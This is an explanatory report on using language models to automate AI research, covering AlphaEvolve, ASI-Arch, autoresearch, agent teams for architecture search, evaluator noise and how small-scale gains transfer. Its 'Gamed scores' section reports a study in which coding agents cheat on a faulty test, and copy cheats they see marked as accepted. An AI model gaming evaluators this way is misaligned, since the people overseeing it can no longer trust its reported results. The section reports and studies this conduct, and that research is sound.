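A language model can read a program, along with earlier attempts and their scores, and write a change that has a reasonable chance of working. The rest of the loop is the same as in older searches.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, was an early system of this kind. It improved one short function at a time. Its successor AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, can rewrite whole files of code, and Google has used it on the software that trains its Gemini models.

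### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that starts with two things from the user. One is a working program, with marks around the parts that the system may change. The other is the evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few other successful programs as examples.
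2. Build a prompt from the parent, the examples, their scores and any background material, such as research papers.
3. Ask a language model for a change, usually as passages of code to find and new code to put in their place.
4. Apply the change to the parent to make a new program.
5. Run the evaluator on the new program.
6. Store the program and its scores in the database.

In pseudocode:

```
database = [starting program and its scores]
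while budget remains:
    parent, examples = select(database)
    prompt = instructions + parent + examples + scores
    change = language_model(prompt)
    child = apply(change, parent)
    child_scores = evaluate(child)
    store(database, child, child_scores)
return best program in database
```

When the system draws programs from the database, it favors those with high scores but also keeps some that differ from the leaders, so that the search doesn't spend all its time on variations of one idea. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many candidates quickly and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones. To save compute, the evaluator can start with small, easy tests and drop any program that fails them.

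| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One Python function, 10 to 20 lines | Up to hundreds of lines in any language |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Model outputs needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Scores it can optimize | One | Several |
| Effect of a stronger language model | No benefit | Better results |

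The drop from millions of candidates to thousands matters most for AI research, where testing a candidate can mean training a model. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours on each one. At that rate, even 2,000 candidates would take 200,000 compute-hours.

They also ran a control much like the one Li and Talwalkar's results show is needed, giving the language model the same starting program every time so that it could not build on its earlier successes. The results were clearly worse on both problems they tried, finding faster ways to multiply matrices and packing spheres around a central one. Using only the small language model also hurt results on the matrix problem. The control shows that building on earlier successes helps when scores are reliable, but neither problem involved the noisy scores that come from training a neural network.

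### Results at Google

The result closest to AI training concerns a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices by splitting them into blocks, and Google wanted a better rule for choosing the block sizes. The evaluator timed each proposed rule on Google's chips, using half of the matrix shapes that engineers had collected from real use. The engineers kept the other half for a final test. The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than it was with the rule experts had written, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

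Those two percentages imply that the kernel was a small part of training. If it took up a share p of the training time and became 1.23 times as fast, total time fell by

p × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.19 × p

so a 1% saving means p was about 5%. Even an instantaneous kernel would have saved only about 5%.

Google's other gains were in running models and managing its data centers:

- **Attention.** FlashAttention is a fast implementation of the transformer's attention mechanism. AlphaEvolve sped up one version, for a model already in heavy use, by 32%, and the code around it by 15%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the public announcement, gives the first figure as "up to" 32.5%. This lowers the cost of running that model, not of training it.
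- **Scheduling.** A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google first tested the rule in a simulator, and measurements after deployment confirmed the gain.
- **Chip design.** AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Google's design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage.

The evidence for the scheduling gain is unusually good, since Google measured it in production. But forecasters would normally count a faster kernel or better scheduling, like other hardware optimization, as extra compute, not as algorithmic progress. The search also saved labor. Novikov and colleagues say the kernel work took days instead of several months of engineering, while the announcement puts the usual time at weeks.

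Later Google publications add many applications but no larger figure for Gemini. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, December 2025) gives the same 0.7%, 23% and 1%. Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve*, describes the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. The update reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing temporary storage, a job that previously took people months, and that it cut unnecessary writes in the Spanner database by 20%.

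The update's largest training gains came from customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers and improved the model's quality. The software company Schrödinger made its models of molecular forces about four times faster to train and run. Google gained much less on Gemini, probably because its engineers had already removed most of the waste from the training code, but the update doesn't describe the customers' starting code.

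### How many small savings make a threefold gain

Suppose each discovery cuts the cost of training by 1% and the savings multiply. After n discoveries, the cost is 0.99^n of its original level. Matching a threefold yearly gain requires

0.99^n = 1/3, so n = ln 3 / −ln 0.99 ≈ 109

or about two discoveries a week. If people kept improving algorithms threefold a year on their own, these 109 savings would double the pace.

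| Cost reduction from each discovery | Discoveries needed for a threefold gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 219 |
| 1% | 109 |
| 5% | 21 |
| 11% | 9.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 |

These numbers assume that no two discoveries overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined four transformer improvements, they got only 22% of the expected gain, measured on a log scale. At that rate, a threefold gain would take about 500 discoveries that each save 1%. Their comparison of the LSTM with the transformer retained 67% of the expected gain, and at that rate it would take about 163.

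Kernels alone could not supply that many. If each kernel takes 5% of training time, there are only 20 of them, and making every one 1.23 times as fast would make training only 1.23 times as fast. Large training runs used about 39% of their chips' theoretical speed in 2025, so perfect software could make them at most 2.6 times as fast on the same chips at the same numerical precision. That one-time gain is less than a year of threefold progress. To keep up that pace, a search has to find better training methods, architectures or data.

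### ASI-Arch

ASI-Arch, a 2025 system from researchers in Shanghai, searched for linear attention architectures. In a standard transformer, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, so the computation only doubles, but the model can lose details from that text.

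In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used language models to propose and code designs, run and debug the training, and analyse the results. The system could look up notes on about 100 research papers. It started from DeltaNet, a linear-attention design from 2024, and tested candidates in stages.

| Stage | Model size | Training text | Designs |
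|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million parameters | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 tested, 1,350 passed |
| Verification | 340 million parameters | 1 billion tokens | About 150 tested, 105 passed |
| Final test | 1.3 billion parameters | 15 billion tokens | 5 tested |

The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 830 GPU-days. The best final design averaged 52.01% on 14 benchmarks, 0.97 percentage points higher than DeltaNet's 51.04%. Mamba2, a design by human researchers, scored 0.34 points higher than DeltaNet.

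The first version of the paper presented this as artificial superintelligence for AI research. The current version has a plainer title and makes a smaller claim, that the system found 105 "state-of-the-art" architectures and that this number grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments run. That growth is weak evidence of accelerating progress, because the standard was low enough for about three quarters of all candidates to pass the first stage, and it stayed fixed at DeltaNet's level. The 105 designs are also mostly alternatives to each other, so a developer can use one of them but can't add up their gains.

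The benchmark gain is also less reliable than it looks. The best design beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the eight accuracy tests that had guided the search, but by only 0.25 on six new tests. Another of the five finalists beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points overall. Scores on single tests vary by much more than these margins. For instance, Gated DeltaNet, a close relative of DeltaNet, scored 6.6 points below it on a set of yes-or-no questions.

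The finalists' speed is a more serious problem. All five processed 18% to 32% fewer training tokens per second than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. Xu and colleagues consider these figures to be in the same practical range as DeltaNet's. But they trained all the models on the same amount of text, and DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more in the time the finalists took. Without a comparison at equal training time, it isn't clear that any of the designs has a compute-equivalent gain above 1.

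The designs mostly recombined existing ideas. The best ones relied on gates, which control how much of each signal passes through, and on small convolutions like the one in Primer. When Xu and colleagues had a language model classify where the ideas in the top 105 designs came from, it attributed 49% to published papers, 45% to the system's own earlier experiments and 7% to original thinking.

Some evidence favors ASI-Arch. Design rules drawn from its winning designs improved three other linear-attention models, by 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points at 340 million parameters. In a comparison using the same language model and 120 attempts each, 37% of ASI-Arch's attempts produced a valid design, compared with 8% for OpenEvolve, an open-source program similar to AlphaEvolve. So specialized checks and background knowledge help a lot, although most attempts still failed.

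*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends this kind of search to preparing training data and designing training algorithms. It also returns to linear attention, where each candidate still takes hours of GPU time to test.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied a much simpler search, which he called autoresearch, to nanochat, the small training program that matches GPT-2. A coding agent edited the training script, trained a model for up to five minutes and measured the loss on held-out text. If the loss fell, the new script became the starting point for the next attempt. Otherwise the agent discarded the change.

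The agent ran about 700 five-minute experiments in two days, for a total of at most 58 hours of training. About 20 changes helped, and Fortune (2026) reports that together they sped up the training of a larger but still small model by 11%. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* reports that the time needed to match GPT-2, a task with a public speed ranking, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

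All the changes the agent found in a 12-layer model also helped in a 24-layer one. This is encouraging, since Karpathy had already tuned the program by hand and didn't expect the agent to find so much. But several changes corrected oversights. One part of the attention mechanism lacked a scaling factor, another component had no regularization (a penalty that discourages overfitting), and some optimizer settings were poor. A company whose code lacks these faults would gain nothing from the corrections.

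If efficiency improves threefold a year, an 11% saving equals five to six weeks of progress, which looks like a very good result for two days of searching. To sustain that pace alone, the agent would need nine or ten equally productive rounds a year on code that gets harder to improve each time. The experiment also had no control, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary program for tuning settings would have found with the same 700 runs.

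### A team of agents with larger tests

The most careful recent search for a language-model architecture used far fewer candidates. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. Each agent kept private notes and could read the whole team's results. Other agents reviewed every proposal before training. The researchers used a formula to choose which agent would propose next, favoring those with recent successes but leaving some chances for the rest.

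Of the team's 80 attempts, 63 produced a trained model of about 150 million parameters. The baseline was Gated DeltaNet-2, a 2026 design and therefore harder to beat than ASI-Arch's baseline. Every model had the same compute budget, so designs that needed more compute per token trained on less text. The equal budget avoids the main flaw in the ASI-Arch comparison.

By the 6 × N × D rule, each test used about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, more than 100 times as much as a test in ASI-Arch's first stage. The 63 tests together used about 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP, close to the amount used to train one of the 1.3-billion-parameter models in the final comparison.

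| Test | Gated DeltaNet-2, 150 million | Winner, 150 million | Gated DeltaNet-2, 1.3 billion | Winner, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.60% | 43.29% | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Finding facts hidden in a text | 25.79% | 29.76% | 66.86% | 67.29% |

The winner therefore kept an advantage in a model about nine times larger, but the size of that advantage changed a great deal. On finding hidden facts, its lead was 21 points on the quick test used during the search, 4 points on the full test at the same model size and 0.4 points in the larger model. The quick test scored answers differently, so luck and scale alone don't explain the first drop. On common-sense questions, the winner went from 0.3 points behind Gated DeltaNet-2 to 1.9 points ahead in the larger model. This was partly because Gated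 DeltaNet-2 did worse at that size than two older designs, the better of which scored 53.90%.

Gated DeltaNet-2 stores information from earlier text in a matrix. One agent added a second memory, a vector that supplies the same context to every query, and others refined it. A later version updated the matrix before the vector, which improved language modelling but made retrieval and common-sense reasoning worse. Another agent used that result to reverse the order, which produced the winning design. Learning from a failed variant is closer to research than the random changes made in earlier searches, although the starting idea built on a published one.

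Liu and colleagues also tested the team's organization. The full team reached 1.04 on the search's own combined score, where the baseline is 0. It reached 0.54 without the scientific backgrounds, 0.56 without private notes and 0.76 when agents simply took turns. Each figure comes from a single search, so luck could account for part of the differences.

Another run rewarded the team only for predicting text well, which is also autoresearch's goal. The winner did better on one of two prediction tests but worse on the other, and it was also worse at answering common-sense questions and finding hidden facts. A search improves whatever its evaluator measures, and sometimes exploits flaws in the evaluator instead.

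### What the language model adds

A language model may help by searching well or by making better designs available. AgentNAS, a system built by Jeong and colleagues, makes it possible to compare the two. Once the model had written a set of interchangeable parts for a task, random choice and evolution did about equally well at combining them, each winning on three of six tasks. The choice of parts mattered much more. On a language-recognition task, 160 random tries within the model's set gave an error of 0.46%, while 1,000 random tries in a general-purpose search space gave 12.99%. Li and Talwalkar found the same pattern for DARTS, but in AgentNAS the language model chooses the building blocks.

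AgentNAS looks somewhat less impressive in repeated runs. Jeong and colleagues ran six of the 17 tasks with ten random seeds. The evolutionary stage improved significantly on the language model's design on three tasks, but its average result was slightly worse on the other three. The researchers did not test large models or models that generate text.

When people choose the building blocks, the language model may add very little. Loo and Braga-Neto (2026), in *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery*, searched for networks that approximate the solutions of physics equations, built from five standard kinds of block. Each run tested 320 designs. They found no clear difference in accuracy between language-model planners and simple rules on any of five problems, and the language-model runs took two to four times as long. The planners' designs mixed more kinds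 of block than the rule-based designs, but had fewer parameters on only two problems. The planners were copies of a small open model, so a stronger model might have done better.

| Search | Designs or changes tested | Compute | Baseline | Gain | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch | 1,773 | 20,000 GPU-hours | DeltaNet | 0.97 points on 14 benchmarks | Higher scores at 1.3 billion parameters, but slower training |
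| Autoresearch | About 700 | At most 58 hours of training | Hand-tuned nanochat | 11% less training time | Held at twice the number of layers |
| AgentNAS | About 4,500 over 17 tasks | About 4,600 GPU-hours | Best published results | Best on 11 of 17 tasks | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues' team | 63 | About 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP | Gated DeltaNet-2 | 2% lower perplexity at 1.3 billion parameters | Held at nine times the size, with a much smaller lead in retrieval |

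None of these gains is nearly as large as the transformer's. The costs are also small by a large company's standards. AgentNAS's 17 main runs cost $988. The language model accounted for $220 of that, so testing ideas cost more than three times as much as producing them, even with these tiny networks.

### Why exact checking makes such a difference

Automated search has had its most striking successes on problems where a computer can check an answer quickly and exactly. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which was 56 years old. A program can check the new method by expanding its formulas and comparing the result with the correct product. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

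A far bigger result followed in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every assignment takes up to 2^n steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had widely used as an assumption, no algorithm could avoid exponential growth. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in work released on October 26, with a proof that a computer had checked line by line. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model had found the core of the method on October 16 with no human input.

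Together with AlphaEvolve's mathematical results, this is strong evidence against the view that current models can only recombine known methods. It also weakens the skeptics' claim that a shortage of good ideas would hold back automated research. It is much weaker evidence that a model could discover a better training method as quickly, because nobody can check a training method in the same way.

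Unlike a proof about 3-SAT, which covers inputs of every size, a training experiment covers only the model size, data and settings that someone has tried. No known theorem accurately predicts how a new method will perform in a much larger model. For example, rebalancing parameters and text helped only in large runs, so a developer would have needed large experiments to confirm the idea, however good the reasoning behind it.

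A decisive test also takes far more compute for a training method than for a proof. Checking a finished proof takes little compute, and a failed proof is easy to discard, but the decisive test of a training method is a full-size run. A run of 10^27 FLOP uses more than 70 million times as much compute as one of Liu and colleagues' tests, so a search has to rely on small experiments whose results vary from run to run. The goal is also less definite than solving 3-SAT within a stated time, because a lower loss captures only part of what makes a model better.

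Some parts of AI development resemble 3-SAT in that a proposed solution is quick to check. A program can compare a proposed kernel's output with the original's and time both on the chip, which is why AlphaEvolve's gains reached production so quickly. A stronger model should find such improvements faster, up to the limits of the hardware. A new optimizer or architecture still has to be tested in training runs, which take time however quickly a model proposes it.

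## Testing candidates cheaply and finding what works at scale

The quality of the evaluator limits how well a search for training methods can work. The evaluator has to use small training runs to identify which candidates will still help when a company trains with thousands of times more compute.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

Suppose a company sets aside 10^27 FLOP for experiments. The table shows three ways to divide that compute, with model sizes based on 20 training tokens per parameter.

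| Number of tests | Compute per test (FLOP) | Model size | Expected gain of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10^21 | 2.9 billion parameters | 4.9 standard deviations above the mean |
| 10,000 | 10^23 | 29 billion parameters | 3.9 |
| 100 | 10^25 | 290 billion parameters | 2.5 |

The last column assumes that the logarithms of the candidates' true gains follow a normal distribution, and that the evaluator measures the gains perfectly. Under these assumptions, running 10,000 times as many tests less than doubles the result. If the average candidate changes nothing and one standard deviation is a gain of about 10%, the best of 100 candidates has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.28, the best of 10,000 a gain of 1.47 and the best of a million a gain of 1.63. A company that chooses the million small tests gets this modest advantage only if the gains carry over to large models.

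Running more tests helps much more if a few candidates are far better than a normal distribution would predict. For instance, if gains twice as large are only four times as rare, running a hundred times as many tests will make the best gain found about ten times larger. The transformer suggests that such outliers exist, although no automated search has found one yet.

### How luck misleads a search

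If a developer trains the same model twice with different random starting values, the scores differ slightly. The candidate with the best score is therefore usually lucky as well as good. Let s be the standard deviation of the true gains, e the standard deviation of the measurement error, and z the number from the table above. The expected true gain of the apparent winner is

z × s² / √(s² + e²)

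If the error is as large as the true spread (e = s), this equals 0.71 × z × s. The apparent winner of 10,000 tests then scores about 5.4 standard deviations above the mean, but its true gain is only 2.7, barely more than the 2.5 expected from 100 tests without error.

Repeating each test reduces the error but leaves compute for fewer candidates. With e = s and enough compute for 10,000 runs, the best choice is somewhere between testing 10,000 candidates once each and testing a few candidates many times each.

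| Candidates | Runs of each | Expected true gain of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.7 standard deviations |
| 2,500 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.5 |

Errors of this size are realistic for small improvements. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) trained the same transformer five times, each for an eighth of the usual length. The loss averaged 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005, or 0.23%. Because loss falls slowly as compute rises, even a small difference in loss corresponds to a much larger difference in compute. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate that a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in estimated compute. By the same rule, 0.23% corresponds to about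 5% of compute, so random variation in a single run can be half as large as a 10% improvement.

Retraining the winner with new random seeds gives an unbiased estimate of its gain, but it doesn't recover better candidates that the search rejected because they scored badly by chance.

### Successive halving

Successive halving saves compute by testing many candidates briefly, keeping the best and testing those for longer. The classic version keeps half of them each round and doubles the compute per candidate. The version below keeps a tenth and uses ten times as much compute per candidate, so each round takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP and all five take 10^27. Testing all 20,000 candidates at the final size would take 2,000 times as much.

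The last two columns show two hypothetical methods. Method A has a constant gain of 1.5, about what the best of 20,000 candidates would have under the assumptions above. Method B starts less efficient than the existing method, but its gain is multiplied by 1.3 with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Round | Candidates | Compute for each (FLOP) | Gain of method A | Gain of method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
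| 1 | 20,000 | 10^22 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 10^23 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 200 | 10^24 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 20 | 10^25 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 10^26 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Method B would easily win the last round, but the search drops it in the first, where a candidate needs a gain of about 1.14 to be in the top tenth. A looser cutoff would still drop it, because at 10^22 FLOP it is worse than the average candidate.

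A search can avoid discarding methods like B by measuring how each candidate's gain changes with scale. If it also tests every candidate at 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, the first round uses only 11% more compute, and the search can extend a line through the three results to 10^26. But extrapolating that far magnifies errors, so a 5% error in each measurement puts the prediction off by about 18%. The first round would then almost certainly keep method B but would lose method A about one time in five. Among 20,000 candidates with constant gains, the highest prediction would also be about 2.3 by chance, so only the larger tests could distinguish method B from a fluke.

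Stopping runs early is riskier than training small models to the end. Wen and colleagues, who compared optimizers at several model sizes, found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. A search that ranks unfinished runs may therefore discard candidates that would have done better by the end.

### How often improvements carry over

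Narang and colleagues re-implemented dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase and tested them with fixed training settings against a baseline with 223 million parameters. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mainly small changes such as SwiGLU, changes that made the model larger or slower, and methods invented in the same codebase. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search, did worse than the baseline, with a final loss of 1.863 compared with 1.838. It used 11% less computation than the baseline, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

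Narang and colleagues checked whether coding errors or poor settings could explain the disappointing results. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the reimplementations, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. The team also tried 25 other configurations of one of the disappointing designs, the Universal Transformer. Only two did better than the first attempt, and neither matched the baseline.

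In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes to a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They measured average accuracy on 12 benchmarks and trained the baseline three times to estimate how much results vary by chance. Six changes seemed to help, six seemed to hurt and seven made no clear difference. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 62% chance that at least one useless change will look significant. After they corrected for this, only two improvements remained significant, and the model with one of them failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

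At 3 billion parameters, all seven promising changes that finished training still beat the baseline, but their order changed. The best at 1.2 billion parameters, a variant of attention called Softpick, came sixth, and the new leader had shown no clear gain in the smaller model. This suggests that a small test can identify a group of useful changes but not the best one in it. The evidence for both points is thin, since Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once and seven changes are too few to establish that the order is unpredictable. Going from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters on the same text is also a much smaller step than a tenfold increase in compute, and a full-size run may be several tenfold increases away.

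AI companies have had similar experiences. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale," as quoted by Epoch AI's Anson Ho.

### What optimizer comparisons add

How much faster a new optimizer appears to be depends heavily on how well the baseline was tuned. Many papers had reported that new optimizers trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW, a widely used optimizer. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe could double its training speed on a model with 100 million parameters. Much of the reported gain had come from comparing tuned new optimizers with a poorly tuned AdamW. The gains from an automated search will be inflated in the same way if it tunes its candidates but not the baseline.

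Muon's remaining advantage shrank as models grew. A scaling law that Wen and colleagues fitted to their runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues dispute the trend. They tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model and derived rules for adjusting its settings at larger sizes. With those rules, Muon kept an advantage of about 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they instead scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, the advantage fell below 1.1 times.

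The two studies are not directly comparable because Wen and colleagues' figure of 1.1 times for their largest models comes from training on eight times as much text per parameter. But Qiu and colleagues found in their own comparison that poor settings alone can make a useful method look useless in a larger model. Kimi K2's Chinese developer used a version of Muon to train the model, which has about a trillion parameters, so the small-scale evidence for the optimizer was at least partly right.

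Good scaling rules can make an algorithm's gain grow with compute. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes a version of Muon that keeps the overall size of each parameter matrix fixed. Its developers tuned the learning rate once, on a model with 208 million active parameters, and calculated it for every larger run. At 6 × 10^21 FLOP, the method was 1.58 times as efficient as a strong Muon baseline, and its lead increased with scale. In the same experiments, the benefits of two architecture changes shrank as compute rose. A search therefore can't discount all small-scale gains by the same amount.

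The choice of score can also change which candidate looks better. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of image generators with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, the Muon optimizer reached a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of training steps. But each Muon step took longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

A method that does better in pre-training can also do worse after further training. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with either the Muon or the AdamW optimizer, then fine-tuned them on small specialized datasets in about 29,000 runs. Muon always gave the lower pre-training loss, but with enough pre-training text, the AdamW models learned the new material better and forgot less of the old. On one mathematics dataset, AdamW overtook Muon at 320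 pre-training tokens per parameter in a model with 30 million parameters, but at only 10 in a model with 600 million. Developers ordinarily use more text than that, so a search that scores only pre-training loss might choose the wrong optimizer for a model that needs further training. The result may not hold for the much longer post-training of commercial models, which Li and colleagues did not test.

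### Whether agents choose informative experiments

Predicting the result of a large training run from small ones requires fitting a scaling law and choosing which small runs to do. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agent systems on 30 such problems, built from published training records. The agents had to predict the results of runs larger than any they could see. In one setting, they received all the smaller results at the start. In the other, they saw a list of experiments with the resources each would use, usually measured in FLOP, and chose which results to get.

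The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average result. The table gives medians for five of the systems.

| System | R² with all results supplied | R² when buying results | Share of the full cost spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.751 | 0.570 | 4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.742 | 0.555 | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.728 | 0.514 | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.753 | 0.255 | 8% |
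| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.723 | 0.235 | 18% |

When given all the data, the eight systems performed almost equally well, and all clearly beat a standard formula, which scored 0.455. When the systems had to choose experiments themselves, their predictions became worse and much less reliable. The share of runs that did no better than guessing the average, or gave no usable answer, rose from 11% to 32%. Runs in which an agent selected every experiment were about as accurate as those in which it was given all the data, so the drop in accuracy came from which experiments the agents chose.

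The language models tended to choose experiments that needed little compute. In one problem with 22 groups of image models, DeepSeek V4 Pro obtained eight results from each of four low-compute groups and two small-scale results from each of 14 others. It assumed that all the groups improved at the same rate and never checked this with a larger run. Its predictions had an R² of −10.8, and the 14 groups with two results each accounted for 96% of the error.

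Meng and colleagues also fitted one fixed formula to experiments chosen by simple rules. With 2% of the full compute, choosing the runs that used the least compute in every group gave a median R² of −1.46. Choosing a mix of low-compute and high-compute runs in each group raised it to about zero. A range of sizes was therefore more useful than a large number of small tests, as the example of method B would suggest.

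The benchmark probably overstates how hard ordinary cases are, because Meng and colleagues kept only problems on which the standard formula did poorly. The agents also knew that the researchers would report their spending, which may have made them too frugal. The study did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. It does show that a system's skill at analysing experiments can differ widely from its skill at choosing them, and an automated researcher with a limited budget needs both.

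### Gamed scores

A candidate can also raise its score without being a better method. It might train on the test text or change how the program calculates the loss. This is a bigger problem in large searches. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the test and scores five standard deviations above the mean. A search with 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of including one. A search with 10,000 will include about ten, and they will all rank above the best of the other candidates, which on average scores 3.9 standard deviations above the mean.

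Language-model agents can knowingly cheat and can learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

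Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team members cheated, mainly because their instructions said that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted.

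Detecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw these cheats in the record went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

One accepted cheat in the record raised the rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

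AlphaEvolve and similar systems could encourage such copying because they show the language model earlier programs along with their scores. An exploit with a high score becomes both a parent for new candidates and an example of what the evaluator accepts. Vaid's experiments are indirect evidence, since none of them involved training a model, honest code could never pass every test, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most of them. A search for training methods also gives agents an honest way to improve their scores, which may make them less likely to cheat.

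Posting warnings and starting again with a fresh agent both reduced cheating. In one experiment, a planted cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 when one honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, and to 2 after a second warning. Warnings helped much less once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, and 82% of agents still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems within the same conversation. A new agent that received only their written notes cheated on 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.

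## How far agents can carry out AI research on their own

Even an evaluator that no agent could cheat would cover only part of AI research. Before a search can start, someone has to choose a question and decide what test would answer it. Afterwards, someone has to judge what the result means and whether to continue with the idea. These decisions are much harder to grade than how well an agent optimizes a given score, which a program can measure.

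How much agents could speed up research depends heavily on the open-ended work. If researchers spend half their time on work with a clear score and half on open-ended work, speeding up the scored half alone can at most double the pace, as in the skeptics' argument. But if agents make the scored half ten times as fast and the open-ended half twice as fast, research overall becomes about 3.3 times as fast.

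AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses the same kind of limit, known as Amdahl's law, to argue against forecasts of explosive progress. But the essay predicts quick gains where success is easy to check, such as in the efficiency of AI systems. This exception is important because algorithmic progress is itself a gain in efficiency, although developers can check such a gain with little compute only in small models.

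### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a way to compare agents with people on work with a clear score. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it makes as much progress as a person would with the same money. The agent makes more progress than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

Suppose people can make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 they spend, while an agent finds one 1% speedup for $500 and then no more. The agent's horizon is $2,500, because people would match its result at that budget. A company would do best to spend $500 on the agent and the rest on people, which would save it $2,000.

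The two curves cross only if the agent's returns diminish faster than people's. According to METR, this happens because agents can find only some kinds of improvement. Once an agent has found those, running it again mostly turns up the same ones, while people go on to find others. Earlier results fit this pattern. On RE-Bench, a 2024 set of seven research-engineering problems, agents did better than human experts at small budgets and worse at large ones.

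METR measured the horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two of the most active contributors estimated that six of their improvements, worth 9.8% in total, had taken 142 hours. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for the other improvements, and estimated that a 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. The estimate leaves out much of the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas.

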